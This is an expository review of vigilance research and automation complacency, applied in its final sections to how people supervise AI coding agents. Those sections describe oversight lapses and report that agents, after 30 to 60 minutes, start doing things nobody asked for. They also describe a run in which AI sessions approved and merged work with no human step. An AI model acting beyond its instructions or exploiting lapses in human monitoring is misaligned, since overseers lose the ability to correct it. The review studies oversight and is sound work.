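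Ian Robertson and colleagues developed the mindlessness theory in the 1990s. They held that a monotonous task does so little to support people's attention that they gradually stop attending and respond by routine. Mackworth's telephone call fits this theory well, because detection recovered after the call although nobody had rested. Hemmerich and colleagues cite other findings that support the theory. People have sometimes performed better when they had a second task than when they had only one undemanding task, and better when researchers made the task more varied.

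The mindlessness theory is less able to explain why people find such tasks tiring. Its defenders can reply that people tire from repeatedly pulling themselves out of a mindless state. Guidetti and colleagues see a bigger problem in the theory's implication that people think less overall, since people on a long watch report plenty of thoughts about other things.

According to mind-wandering theory, detection falls because attention drifts from the display to unrelated thoughts, such as a dinner plan or an argument from last week. The theory therefore predicts that these thoughts increase as detection falls, whereas depletion theory predicts that they become rarer because they draw on the same shrinking pool of mental resources. Many studies have found an increase, but few have checked whether performance falls most in the people whose thoughts drift most.

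*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) checked this in 310 students. For ten minutes the students saw single digits and had to press a key for every digit except 3, which appeared about 5 percent of the time. This reverses Mackworth's arrangement, because people act on ordinary events and hold back on the rare one, much as a supervisor does when clicking through permission prompts. Fifteen times during the task, the students were asked to rate where their attention had just been, from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task).

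From the first third of the task to the last, accuracy fell by about 7 percent and the mind-wandering rating rose by about 26 percent. The two changes were substantially correlated (−0.48), which counts against the depletion prediction. But the average rating only rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, so most people still considered themselves nearly on-task at the end. The correlation also doesn't show which change came first, since people who notice themselves making mistakes may give up and start to daydream.

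Students who said they had been more motivated showed a smaller rise in mind-wandering and kept their response times steadier, but their accuracy fell no less than other students'. If mind-wandering were the main cause of the errors, their accuracy should have fallen less. The students rated their motivation only after finishing, though, so the ratings may partly reflect how they thought the task had gone.

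### Losing control of attention

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed the resource-control account in 2015, a year before they challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity. They assumed that the total amount of attention stays constant through a watch and is shared between the task and unrelated thoughts, which the mind drifts towards by default. Executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist distraction, holds attention on the task but weakens over time. An easy task leaves attention to spare, so people can daydream through it without missing anything, but on a hard task any drift in attention makes their performance worse.

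This explains why watching can be both tedious and tiring, but not why control would weaken if no mental resource runs out. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people settle into less effortful strategies as they learn how rarely signals come. Hemmerich and colleagues find this explanation rather abstract.

Two early tests went against the account, though neither measured quite the right thing. Zholdassova and colleagues found no loss of executive control over time, but didn't measure vigilance alongside it. Satterfield and colleagues wore down people's executive control before a vigilance task and found that their performance over time was no different from other people's.

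Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, measured vigilance and executive control together by reanalysing data from 617 people, of whom they kept 589. The task lasted almost 33 minutes without a break, with a new trial every 4.1 seconds. On most trials, people saw a row of five arrows and reported which way the middle one pointed. On a fifth of trials, the middle arrow sat clearly above or below its usual position. People had to press a different key for this critical signal. On another fifth, a countdown appeared instead, and people had to stop it as fast as they could.

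The arrows also provided the measure of control. People are slower and make more errors when the outer arrows point the opposite way to the middle one, and this interference should grow if control weakens. Over the six blocks of the task, interference grew and hits on the displaced arrow declined. The researchers then compared the third of participants whose interference grew most with the third whose interference did not grow. Hits fell more steeply in the group whose control had weakened, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.16 against 0.04.

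Control and detection decline together, but the connection is weak. Across individuals, the correlation between the two changes was only −0.14, so one accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation may look small partly because the estimate of each person's change in control was unreliable. It is harder to explain why hits also fell in people who had lost no control at all. Countdown responses also slowed more in the group whose control had held up, the opposite of what a loss of control would predict.

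In a second dataset of 340 people, Luna and colleagues again found that hits fell more steeply among those who lost control, and this time some of the countdown measures agreed with the theory. They conclude that something besides control must contribute to the decrement, and suggest motivation as one possibility. They did not measure mind-wandering, so they could not test whether weaker control leads to wandering thoughts.

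### The price of paying attention

In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues offered a reason why people withdraw attention from a task. Attention can serve only a few purposes at a time, so using it for one task means giving up whatever else it could have done, a loss they called the opportunity cost. In their view, as *When do we experience effort?* explains, the feeling of effort is how people experience this cost, and not necessarily a sign that a mental resource is running low.

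*Feeling the force* explains that a hard task should carry a higher opportunity cost than an easy one because it prevents more daydreaming, which is always available and immediately pleasant. If the reward for a task is fixed, the balance between reward and opportunity cost also gets worse with time, so people should gradually withdraw effort. This account can be tested, because detection should hold up if the value of paying attention doesn't fall.

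Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, tested this with an $18 reward. An earlier study by the same group had found that rewarding people throughout a task improved their overall performance but left the decline as steep as before. This looked like good evidence for depletion, but the researchers then noticed that falling motivation could also explain it. When each error costs a small amount, the money still at stake shrinks as the task goes on, so people have less reason to attend.

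Participants watched photographs fade into one another every 800 milliseconds. They pressed a key for city scenes, which made up 90 percent, and held back for mountains. Both versions of the task began with $18 at stake. In the small-loss version, each press on a mountain cost 25 cents, so by the halfway point only about $9 was still at stake. In the large-loss version, the whole $18 depended on a single mountain with a green outline. Participants expected it at a random moment, but it always came after ten minutes, and the full amount remained at stake until then.

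The study had four groups of 18 people, with one person excluded from the second group. Each group did two versions of the task, and sensitivity changed as follows:

| First task | Change in d′ per minute | Second task | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | Large loss | −0.01 |
| Large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No reward | −0.105 | Large loss | −0.003 |
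| Large loss | −0.033 | Large loss | +0.017 |

Whenever the large-loss version came second, the decline disappeared. Practice alone can't explain this, because people who did the small-loss version second still got worse. But when the large-loss version came first, one group declined as steeply as people with no reward, while another showed no significant decline. That second group may still have declined modestly, because 18 people are too few to rule it out.

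Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task makes extra demands, or that people need experience of a task before they can judge what it's worth. Alternatively, the large stake may have become more pressing over time. People doing the task a second time knew roughly how long it lasted, so if they hadn't yet seen the outlined mountain, they had reason to expect it soon.

Depletion theory in its simple form can't explain a decline that vanishes without rest. A longer experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues, which Esterman and colleagues also discuss, poses the same problem. After two hours of work, people performed worse and their pupils widened less in response to what they saw. Both measures recovered when the researchers offered a reward. In another experiment, by Reteig and colleagues, an unexpected reward after an hour reversed only part of the decline. A compromise that Hemmerich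 and colleagues review could account for both results. People may have a reserve of energy that they use only when the task seems worth it, in which case a reward would produce a temporary recovery.

### Tempting alternatives and regular scores

If the appeal of other activities contributes to the decline in detection, people should turn to a distraction as a task goes on. In *Inattention over time-on-task*, Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025) had participants watch a stream of letters for about 20 minutes and press a key whenever a letter repeated. At any point, participants could play a video of a talk about magic and the brain on the same screen. The researchers told half of them that they could leave early if they did well enough.

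In the first study, with 157 people in a laboratory, hits fell more slowly in the group that hoped to leave early. The second study, with 284 people online, found the same and also asked about motivation during the task. Motivation fell in both groups, but more slowly in the group with the incentive. This fits the opportunity-cost account, although the incentive slowed the decline without stopping it. The evidence from the video is weaker, because neither study found a significant overall rise in watching, only a difference between the groups in how watching changed.

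In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the share of participants with the video on rose more clearly, from about 18 percent at the start to 37 percent at the end. Drody and colleagues argue that people whose resources were running out should be less inclined to take on a second activity. This argument is persuasive if the video takes effort to follow, but less so if people put it on for relief from the letters.

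Feedback provides another test, because it gives people information without rest. In the first experiment of *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, 595 students spent nine minutes looking for zeros among normal and backward Ds. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, but only half saw their accuracy score during it. Between the first block and the last, d′ fell by 0.60 standardised units in students who saw no score and stayed level in those who did. Much of the benefit appeared immediately after the first score. From the second block on, d′ declined in both groups, by 0.50 in students who saw no score and 0.27 in those who did.

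In a second experiment, twice as long and with 99 students, performance again declined less with feedback. A third, with 281 students at a more selective university, showed no benefit. Those students scored higher on reasoning tests, and in the pooled data feedback had helped low scorers most. The researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data. The first two experiments still count against simple depletion, since both groups had the same pauses. They also suggest that people may let their performance slip because they can't tell that it's slipping, a possibility the other accounts mostly overlook.

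Measurements of the decrement also help in judging the theories. More frequent lapses fit the mind-wandering and resource-control theories. The depletion theory predicts a loss of sensitivity, so the weak evidence for such a loss counts against it. None of the five theories easily explains why the response criterion becomes stricter.

Broadbent concluded in 1971 that no single theory would cover all the phenomena of vigilance. Lupiáñez and colleagues reached much the same view in 2026 and expect progress to come from models that combine attentional control, motivation and mind-wandering. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which detection declined under low and high mental load but held steady at an intermediate level, though a later study did not replicate the result.

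### What the accounts predict for someone watching an agent

If a supervisor has spent an hour approving a coding agent's commands, nearly all of them harmless, the theories predict different effects from changing the job. The experiments above don't establish any of these effects for people supervising agents.

If the depletion explanation is right, the supervisor needs fewer actions to judge. Letting the agent read files without asking should save attention for the commands that matter, and a pause should restore attention already used. A bonus for catching mistakes might improve detection throughout the session, but detection should still fall as fast as it would without the bonus.

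If the mindlessness or mind-wandering explanation is right, removing prompts could make detection worse, because the supervisor would have less to do. Detection would likely decline less if the work required some thought, such as writing down what each change is meant to achieve before approving it. A supervisor whose mind has wandered would likely miss obvious dangers as well as subtle ones.

Resource-control theory predicts that daydreaming does little harm while the agent is listing folders but impairs detection once the agent starts to rewrite something complicated. Anything that keeps the purpose of the watch in mind should help, particularly late in the session.

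On the opportunity-cost account, the supervisor needs a lasting reason to care. Detection should fall faster when an inbox or a second project is open in another window. It should hold up longer while the supervisor still faces a serious personal consequence, such as responsibility for a release at the end of the run, and drop once that has passed. A warning with nothing at stake may not be enough to sustain it, as in Mackworth's danger-zone condition.

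Researchers could test the first two predictions against each other by removing half the harmless prompts for some supervisors, keeping the number of planted errors the same, and comparing how many each group catches in the second hour. With fewer prompts, detection should fall less steeply if depletion theory is right and more steeply if mindlessness theory is right. The researchers would also need to measure the response criterion, because removing prompts makes the planted errors a larger share of what supervisors see.

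## Do people who monitor reliable automation miss its failures?

People who monitor reliable automation often miss its failures, but the length of the watch explains only some of the misses. Mackworth's participants had to detect the double jump without help from a machine. Someone who monitors an automated system has to act only when it fails, and it usually works. This reliability gives people a reason to stop checking, regardless of how long they have been watching.

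Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, describe two airline accidents in which crews missed something they should have been monitoring. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a landing-gear light that hadn't come on because its bulb had burned out, and they didn't notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. In 2013 none of the four pilots in the cockpit of an airliner approaching San Francisco noticed that it had slowed to an unsafe speed, although an instrument in plain view showed it. Both crews were relying on automation to hold the altitude or the speed.

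### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the usual way of automating work makes monitoring failures likely. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, usually checking that the automation is working and taking over when it isn't.

People are poorly suited both to taking over from automation and to checking that it works. Taking over requires skill, which operators lose when a machine does the task every day. They also have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when the job is hardest. On checking, Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even highly motivated people can't attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An automatic alarm could do the checking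 instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also described a problem that closer attention wouldn't solve. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge added that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

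Bainbridge based the argument mainly on industrial process control and hadn't measured how often people miss the failures of a reliable machine. Raja Parasuraman's group measured this about a decade later.

### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. There were 16 gauge faults in every ten-minute block. The automation usually corrected the fault within four seconds. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press a key.

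For half the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 percent) in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 (56.25 percent) for the rest. For the other half, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone did four half-hour sessions.

The researchers expected constant reliability to produce more complacency. They based this on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view becomes harder to change if the device keeps behaving the same way. They expected people to stay more open-minded about how well the automation worked if its reliability varied.

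The results fitted the prediction. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in each of the 11 that followed. After the fourth block, people whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those with constant reliability stayed low. The researchers then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up, although both groups had been equally good at the task when they did it by hand during training.

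The constant-reliability group's detection stayed low throughout, and much of the gap opened because the other group improved, so this doesn't look like a vigilance decrement.

The level of reliability made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. People whose automation missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose automation missed two. This rules out the idea that the varying group did well only because it saw more failures. It also makes simple trust a doubtful explanation, because people had no good reason to trust automation that missed nearly half of all faults. The instructions may have contributed to the missed faults, because the researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel while also supervising the gauges. But since everyone got the same instructions, they can't explain why the varying group did better.

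*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes of automation, failure detection differed substantially between constant and varying reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant, so complacency in these experiments depended on having something else to do.

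Poor supervision is also hard to see while the automation is working. If the automation catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches one of the other two, together they catch 15. If the person catches neither, the total is still 14. The difference becomes obvious only when the automation stops and the person has to catch all 16 alone.

### A single failure

Parasuraman's participants saw at least two failures every ten minutes, far more than a pilot would expect from a real system. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested people with automation that failed only once. The failure came in either the first or last ten minutes of a half-hour session, and fewer people caught it when it came late.

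This may be a vigilance decrement, but the people who faced the late failure had also seen the automation work perfectly for at least ten minutes longer. The design can't separate the effect of a longer watch from that of a longer record of success. It also yields only one hit or miss per person, which is too little to estimate anyone's sensitivity or response criterion. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare people who had watched for equally long but had seen different records of reliability.

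Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They connected it with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it against other information. In their model, both come from how people allocate attention. Someone who skips a check and suffers no consequence has less reason to make the next one, so people gradually come to neglect a reliable system.

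Skipping checks can also be sensible. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency. If a gauge almost never goes wrong and other work is urgent, it is best to check the gauge only occasionally, and a person who does so will sometimes miss a fault. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that people checked less often than they should have, given the consequences of a missed fault and the demands of their other work. Few experiments establish how often people should check.

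Complacency and the vigilance decrement also call for different remedies. A break relieves the decrement, but a supervisor who has used a system for a year without trouble may neglect it from the start of the day, and a break would not reduce their trust in it. Seeing the system fail might help more, as it did for the constant-reliability group when the automation shut down.

### Pilots who were meant to be watching

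Casner and Schooler tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. In an airline cockpit, the pilot flying operates the controls, while the pilot monitoring checks what the aircraft is doing and must call out when it reaches or leaves certain altitudes. Each pilot in the study had nine of these callouts to make over three flight segments, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average.

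The pilots missed 35 of the 142 recorded callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all nine. But they were no more likely to miss the third callout in a segment than the first. Casner and Schooler attribute this to radio calls and other duties, which seldom let the pilots watch without interruption for more than a few minutes.

This is weaker evidence against a decrement than it may seem. The watches were short, although the researchers reply that laboratory studies find most of the decline within 15 minutes. Each position had only 47 or 48 callouts, so a drop in detection of ten percentage points might not have been statistically significant. Callouts are also routine and due at altitudes the pilot knows in advance, so they are easier to anticipate than malfunctions.

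Pilots who were only monitoring when a callout was due made it 82 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for those who were talking or operating equipment. The pilots didn't seem to time their other work to avoid the callouts, perhaps because they couldn't postpone a request from air traffic control.

About every two minutes, the experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 36 percent of the time, and 43 percent of the time when they weren't busy with anything else. When there were breaks between callouts, the pilots did most of their daydreaming then and missed little because of it. During arrivals, callouts came one after another, but the pilots still daydreamed. They made 91 percent of those callouts successfully when they next reported thinking about the flight, and 68 percent when they next reported thinking about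 something else.

These thoughts were at least as common at the start of a segment as later on, whereas mind-wandering theory would predict that they build up. Casner and Schooler suggest that novices in a laboratory need time to learn how seldom a task needs their attention, while experienced pilots already know. This resembles complacency in that the lapse of attention comes from past experience and doesn't take a long watch to develop.

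However, trust in the automation doesn't explain the daydreaming well, because the monitoring pilots' minds wandered about a third of the time whether the other pilot was using the autopilot or flying by hand. The pilots' role mattered more. With the automation flying the aircraft, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21 percent of the time when they were the pilot flying and 41 percent when they were the pilot monitoring. Both roles then consisted largely of watching the automation, so being responsible for the controls may have kept the pilots' attention on the flight.

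### Rare targets

A reliable machine seldom fails, and people miss rare things more often, even when they have unlimited time to look. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave people a simulated baggage-screening task and varied how often targets appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

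Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the images in these searches stay on screen until the person moves on, unlike the brief signals in the older vigilance experiments.

People miss rare signals partly because they adopt a stricter response criterion, as the best-criterion formula predicts. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that an earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz found a shift in criterion and no loss of sensitivity.

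When most images contain no target, people also learn to give up after inspecting less of each one, which makes them faster but less accurate. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked directly at. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" can also get into the habit of pressing that key, and press it before they have finished looking.

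Early stopping can't directly explain misses on a display that keeps moving, because there is no separate image to stop searching. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of continuous watching in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. They attribute the low prevalence effect there to activation thresholds, roughly the amount of evidence a watcher needs before reacting to an item. Live monitoring is more like this task than like reading one X-ray after another.

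Feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse. If a screener learns after every image whether the answer was right, the long run of correct "nothing there" answers confirms that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and Wolfe in which people looking for road hazards showed the effect only when they received feedback. Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite and count doubtful cases as targets, though this is more common when they sort single items than when they search a scene. When Kunar and colleagues gave people feedback that exaggerated their misses in a mammogram task, those people became too willing to report a target. The effect therefore seems to depend on how common people believe targets are, as well as how common they actually are.

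The low-prevalence effect also appears in hospitals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, with cancer in half of them. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the later session. The two conditions differed in setting as well as prevalence, so rarity may not account for the whole difference. But radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic even though they had every reason to take care with real patients.

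People can be far worse at detecting extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players also had less chance to learn what the rare items looked like, which may have added to the misses. A screener who is good at finding common threats can therefore still be poor at finding a particular rare one, and an overall hit rate would hide this.

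These misses can happen without a long watch. A radiologist who has read thousands of healthy scans brings that experience to the first scan of the day. Miss rates for whole professions also don't show whether people miss more as a shift goes on. For example, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95 percent for baggage screeners, which measures only the share of threats that got through.

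### Automated driving

Driving studies test the effect of time on watch more directly. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch the road for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, looking for hazards that the automation might not detect. Detection fell steeply and responses slowed as the drive went on. Participants rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, much as people do after laboratory vigilance tasks. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a later simulator study by members of the same team, in which monitoring again got worse with time.

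The drivers only had to watch the road. In Parasuraman's experiments, people with no other task caught nearly all of the automation's failures, so a good explanation for the decline is a vigilance decrement rather than complacency about an automated task that competes with other work.

Manual driving is tiring too, so a decline during automated driving doesn't prove that automation made it worse. The same researchers compared the two in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) and found a larger decline with automation. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on real roads in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. People drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, both by hand and with partial automation, where the car steers and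 controls its speed but the driver must supervise. Over eight consecutive periods, their responses to a detection task slowed more when the automation was on. How much they slowed also varied by car, which the researchers attributed to differences in the controls and displays. However, a driver who is slow to respond to a test signal might still brake in time for a pedestrian.

Other studies give less consistent results. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used brain recordings and found that attention dropped early in automated driving, apparently because the task seemed undemanding, and that a later decline followed prolonged driving whether or not the car was automated. In *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, time had no overall effect on responses to hazards, although they slowed slightly under automation. Together, the driving studies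 support a real decline with time, but its size depends heavily on the task. A study that measured only the change from the start of a drive to its end would miss the early drop in attention.

### Does the decline appear in real jobs?

In 1987 the applied psychologist Robert Mackie asked whether vigilance research was ready to recommend countermeasures. Forty years of laboratory studies had found that vigilance declines during a task, but there was much less evidence from working operators, and some of it showed little or no decline. Casner and Schooler repeat one of Mackie's reasons for doubt, that people in real jobs seldom watch for long without interruption. They cite studies of lifeguards and prison guards whose other duties kept interrupting their scanning. Rann and Almor similarly note that modern attention tests may not fully generalise to jobs where people have to coordinate several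 tasks over long periods.

Researchers often list occupations in which the vigilance decrement occurs. Haubert, Walsh and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, name air traffic control, power transmission, nuclear plants, security cameras and baggage screening. In their experiment, people did a simplified air traffic task, watching pairs of lines for 40 minutes. The lines showed a collision course in 3.3 percent of the displays. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.88 in the first ten minutes to 3.22 in the last, and the response criterion (c) rose from 0.22 to 0.43. Those averages correspond to a fall in hits from about 96 to 88 percent, which would triple the misses. But actual controllers also talk to pilots and plan ahead, and the experiment included neither.

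Field evidence is scarce partly because few workplaces know which signals their staff missed. Baggage screening is an exception, because airports already project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags and record who reports them. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analyzed four months of these records in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*. Screeners caught fewer fake threats in longer shifts, but only when they had many bags to check per minute. In those busy shifts, the decline began within the first ten minutes.

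This is the best available answer to Mackie, because the screeners were trained employees doing their ordinary work. It also fits the laboratory finding that a high event rate can make the decline steeper. But busy periods may differ in other ways, such as noise or pressure from a queue, and a drop in hits could reflect either lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. The quieter shifts showed no comparable decline, which supports Mackie. A decrement seems most likely in jobs that require fast, continuous judgement, and less likely where the pace is slow or other duties interrupt the watch. The pilots' results suggest that such duties also cause misses.

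Drone operators, unlike busy screeners, have long stretches in which almost nothing happens. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles mostly ran themselves and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants found it harder to stay focused as the hours passed, and were distracted almost half of the time.

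Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second best, who scored only 1 percent below the top performer, switched regularly between the vehicles and other things, watching just closely enough to step in when needed. That strategy worked in a simulation where the operator could safely look away for a few minutes. It would be much riskier if a failure appeared without warning and had to be caught within seconds, as on the road.

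## Is supervising an AI agent the same kind of task as keeping watch?

Supervising an AI agent resembles keeping watch in that dangerous events are rare and missing one can have serious consequences. Most other features of the task differ, and how they differ depends on whether the supervisor approves prompts, watches a live run or reviews a finished one. Many supervisors start the agent, turn to other work and look at the result later, so they aren't keeping watch.

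The table compares the three forms of supervision with a radar watch, using figures from Mackworth's clock test where available. The entries for agents describe common arrangements in coding work and aren't measurements.

| Feature | Radar watch | Approving prompts | Watching a live run | Reviewing a finished run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 60 a minute | Perhaps one a minute | Bursts too fast to read, then long gaps | As fast as the reviewer likes |
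| Prevalence | About one event in 150 | Unknown, probably very low | Unknown, probably very low | Unknown for dangerous actions, higher for ordinary bugs |
| What counts as a signal | One known thing, the double jump | Any harmful action | Any harmful action or wrong turn | Any fault in the result or in how the agent got there |
| Memory load | The size of an ordinary step | The instructions and the agent's earlier actions | The same, while new actions keep arriving | Lower when old and new versions sit side by side |
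| Who sets the pace | The display | The supervisor | The agent | The reviewer |
| How long the evidence stays | About a second | Until the supervisor answers | Until it scrolls away, though a log may remain | As long as the reviewer needs |
| Other work | None | Usually some | Usually some | Sometimes some |

### Which features predict a decline

A supervisor who answers 200 prompts in three hours judges about one a minute. Parasuraman and Davies expected sensitivity to fall only at 24 events a minute or more, so the event rate gives little reason to expect a decline. But in the 1995 meta-analysis, a slow pace did not protect against decline in the few tests of cognitive judgements from memory.

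A live run has no steady event rate, because an agent may open twenty files within seconds and then wait minutes for a test to finish. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour night in which coding agents built 11 features for a phone app, and found that the model was working only 26 percent of the time. Someone watching would have faced long, irregular gaps between bursts of activity, and irregular gaps make a watch more demanding. The actions would also have scrolled out of view, which makes them similar to the brief signals for which Broadbent found a decline. Live watching combines fast bursts, brief evidence and a heavy memory load, so the older research predicts the steepest decline for it.

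It predicts no decline in vigilance when someone reviews a finished run, because the reviewer sets the pace and the evidence stays in view. A reviewer can still tire after several hours, or stop searching too early because faults are rare. Early stopping can happen with the first file of the morning, before time on task could have had an effect.

When signals are rare, people miss a larger share of them from the start of a watch, and they also tend to require stronger evidence before reporting one as the watch goes on. This applies to all three forms of supervision as much as to radar.

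The effect of having no clear definition of the signal is harder to predict. A radar operator knows what a blip looks like, but the same delete command can be routine in a folder of temporary files and disastrous in a folder of customer records. An unclear signal should cause more misses at every stage of a run, as it may have in the baggage-screening game, where players found few of the rarest kinds of item. None of the experiments described so far shows that it makes the decline steeper.

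Doing other tasks breaks up the watch, which may be why the Boeing 747 pilots showed no decline within a flight segment, but those tasks also made the pilots miss more callouts. A supervisor who is also working on a second project may therefore show little vigilance decrement and still miss a great deal.

### How developers supervise agents

Most of these predictions assume that someone is watching the agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day, in July and August 2025. They found that the developers seldom watched an agent while it worked, and sorted their supervision into four forms. Two of these come before the run. Developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and they draft a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces.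 The other two are monitoring during the run and reviewing the result afterwards.

The developers talked most about reviewing and rarely monitored a run live. Most didn't deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did look skimmed it. Some noticed trouble from incidental cues, such as a run taking abnormally long. One found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. If that is common, the agent makes more errors while a supervisor who has been watching from the start becomes less attentive. Mackworth's double jumps didn't become more frequent as the watch went on, so his results can't show what happens when errors increase as attention declines.

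Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. Longer tasks might make people watch more, but could also make watching less practical. In Blahunka's overnight run, one AI session approved the plans, two other AI models reviewed each change, and the first session merged the result, so no step required a person. Both sources are narrow, since Blahunka is one developer working on one app, and 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

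Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries of the changes. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". A rested reviewer with the same knowledge of Go would probably have missed the same mistakes.

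There were exceptions, including another developer who read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. But even careful reviewers faced a repetitive task. Whenever they asked the agent to fix something, they had to review the code again in case it had changed other parts. After each round, fewer faults probably remain and the reviewer has already seen most of the code, which makes skimming more likely.

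People do watch agents when the wait is short. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, including engineers, designers and researchers, whose agents took from 15 seconds to several minutes. Ten said they often watched to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's activity log illegible. Eleven also switched to other work during waits, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media.

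One participant missed the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it. People know that a run will end, so missing the end suggests lapses of attention. These periods of watching were probably too short for a decline like the one in the clock test, although detection in some faster laboratory tasks gets worse within three to five minutes.

The two sets of interviews may differ because of the length of the wait, the kind of agent, or what people count as watching. For example, someone who glances at a log every minute or so might say they often watch, while a researcher might reasonably describe the same person as rarely monitoring.

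People can stay active in a session without thinking about its content, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, so activity doesn't prove that someone is keeping watch. One participant knew what the final result should be and didn't care which commands the AI used to get there. Participants adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Someone who decides at the outset that a task doesn't deserve close attention may look the same in an approval log as someone whose attention has failed.

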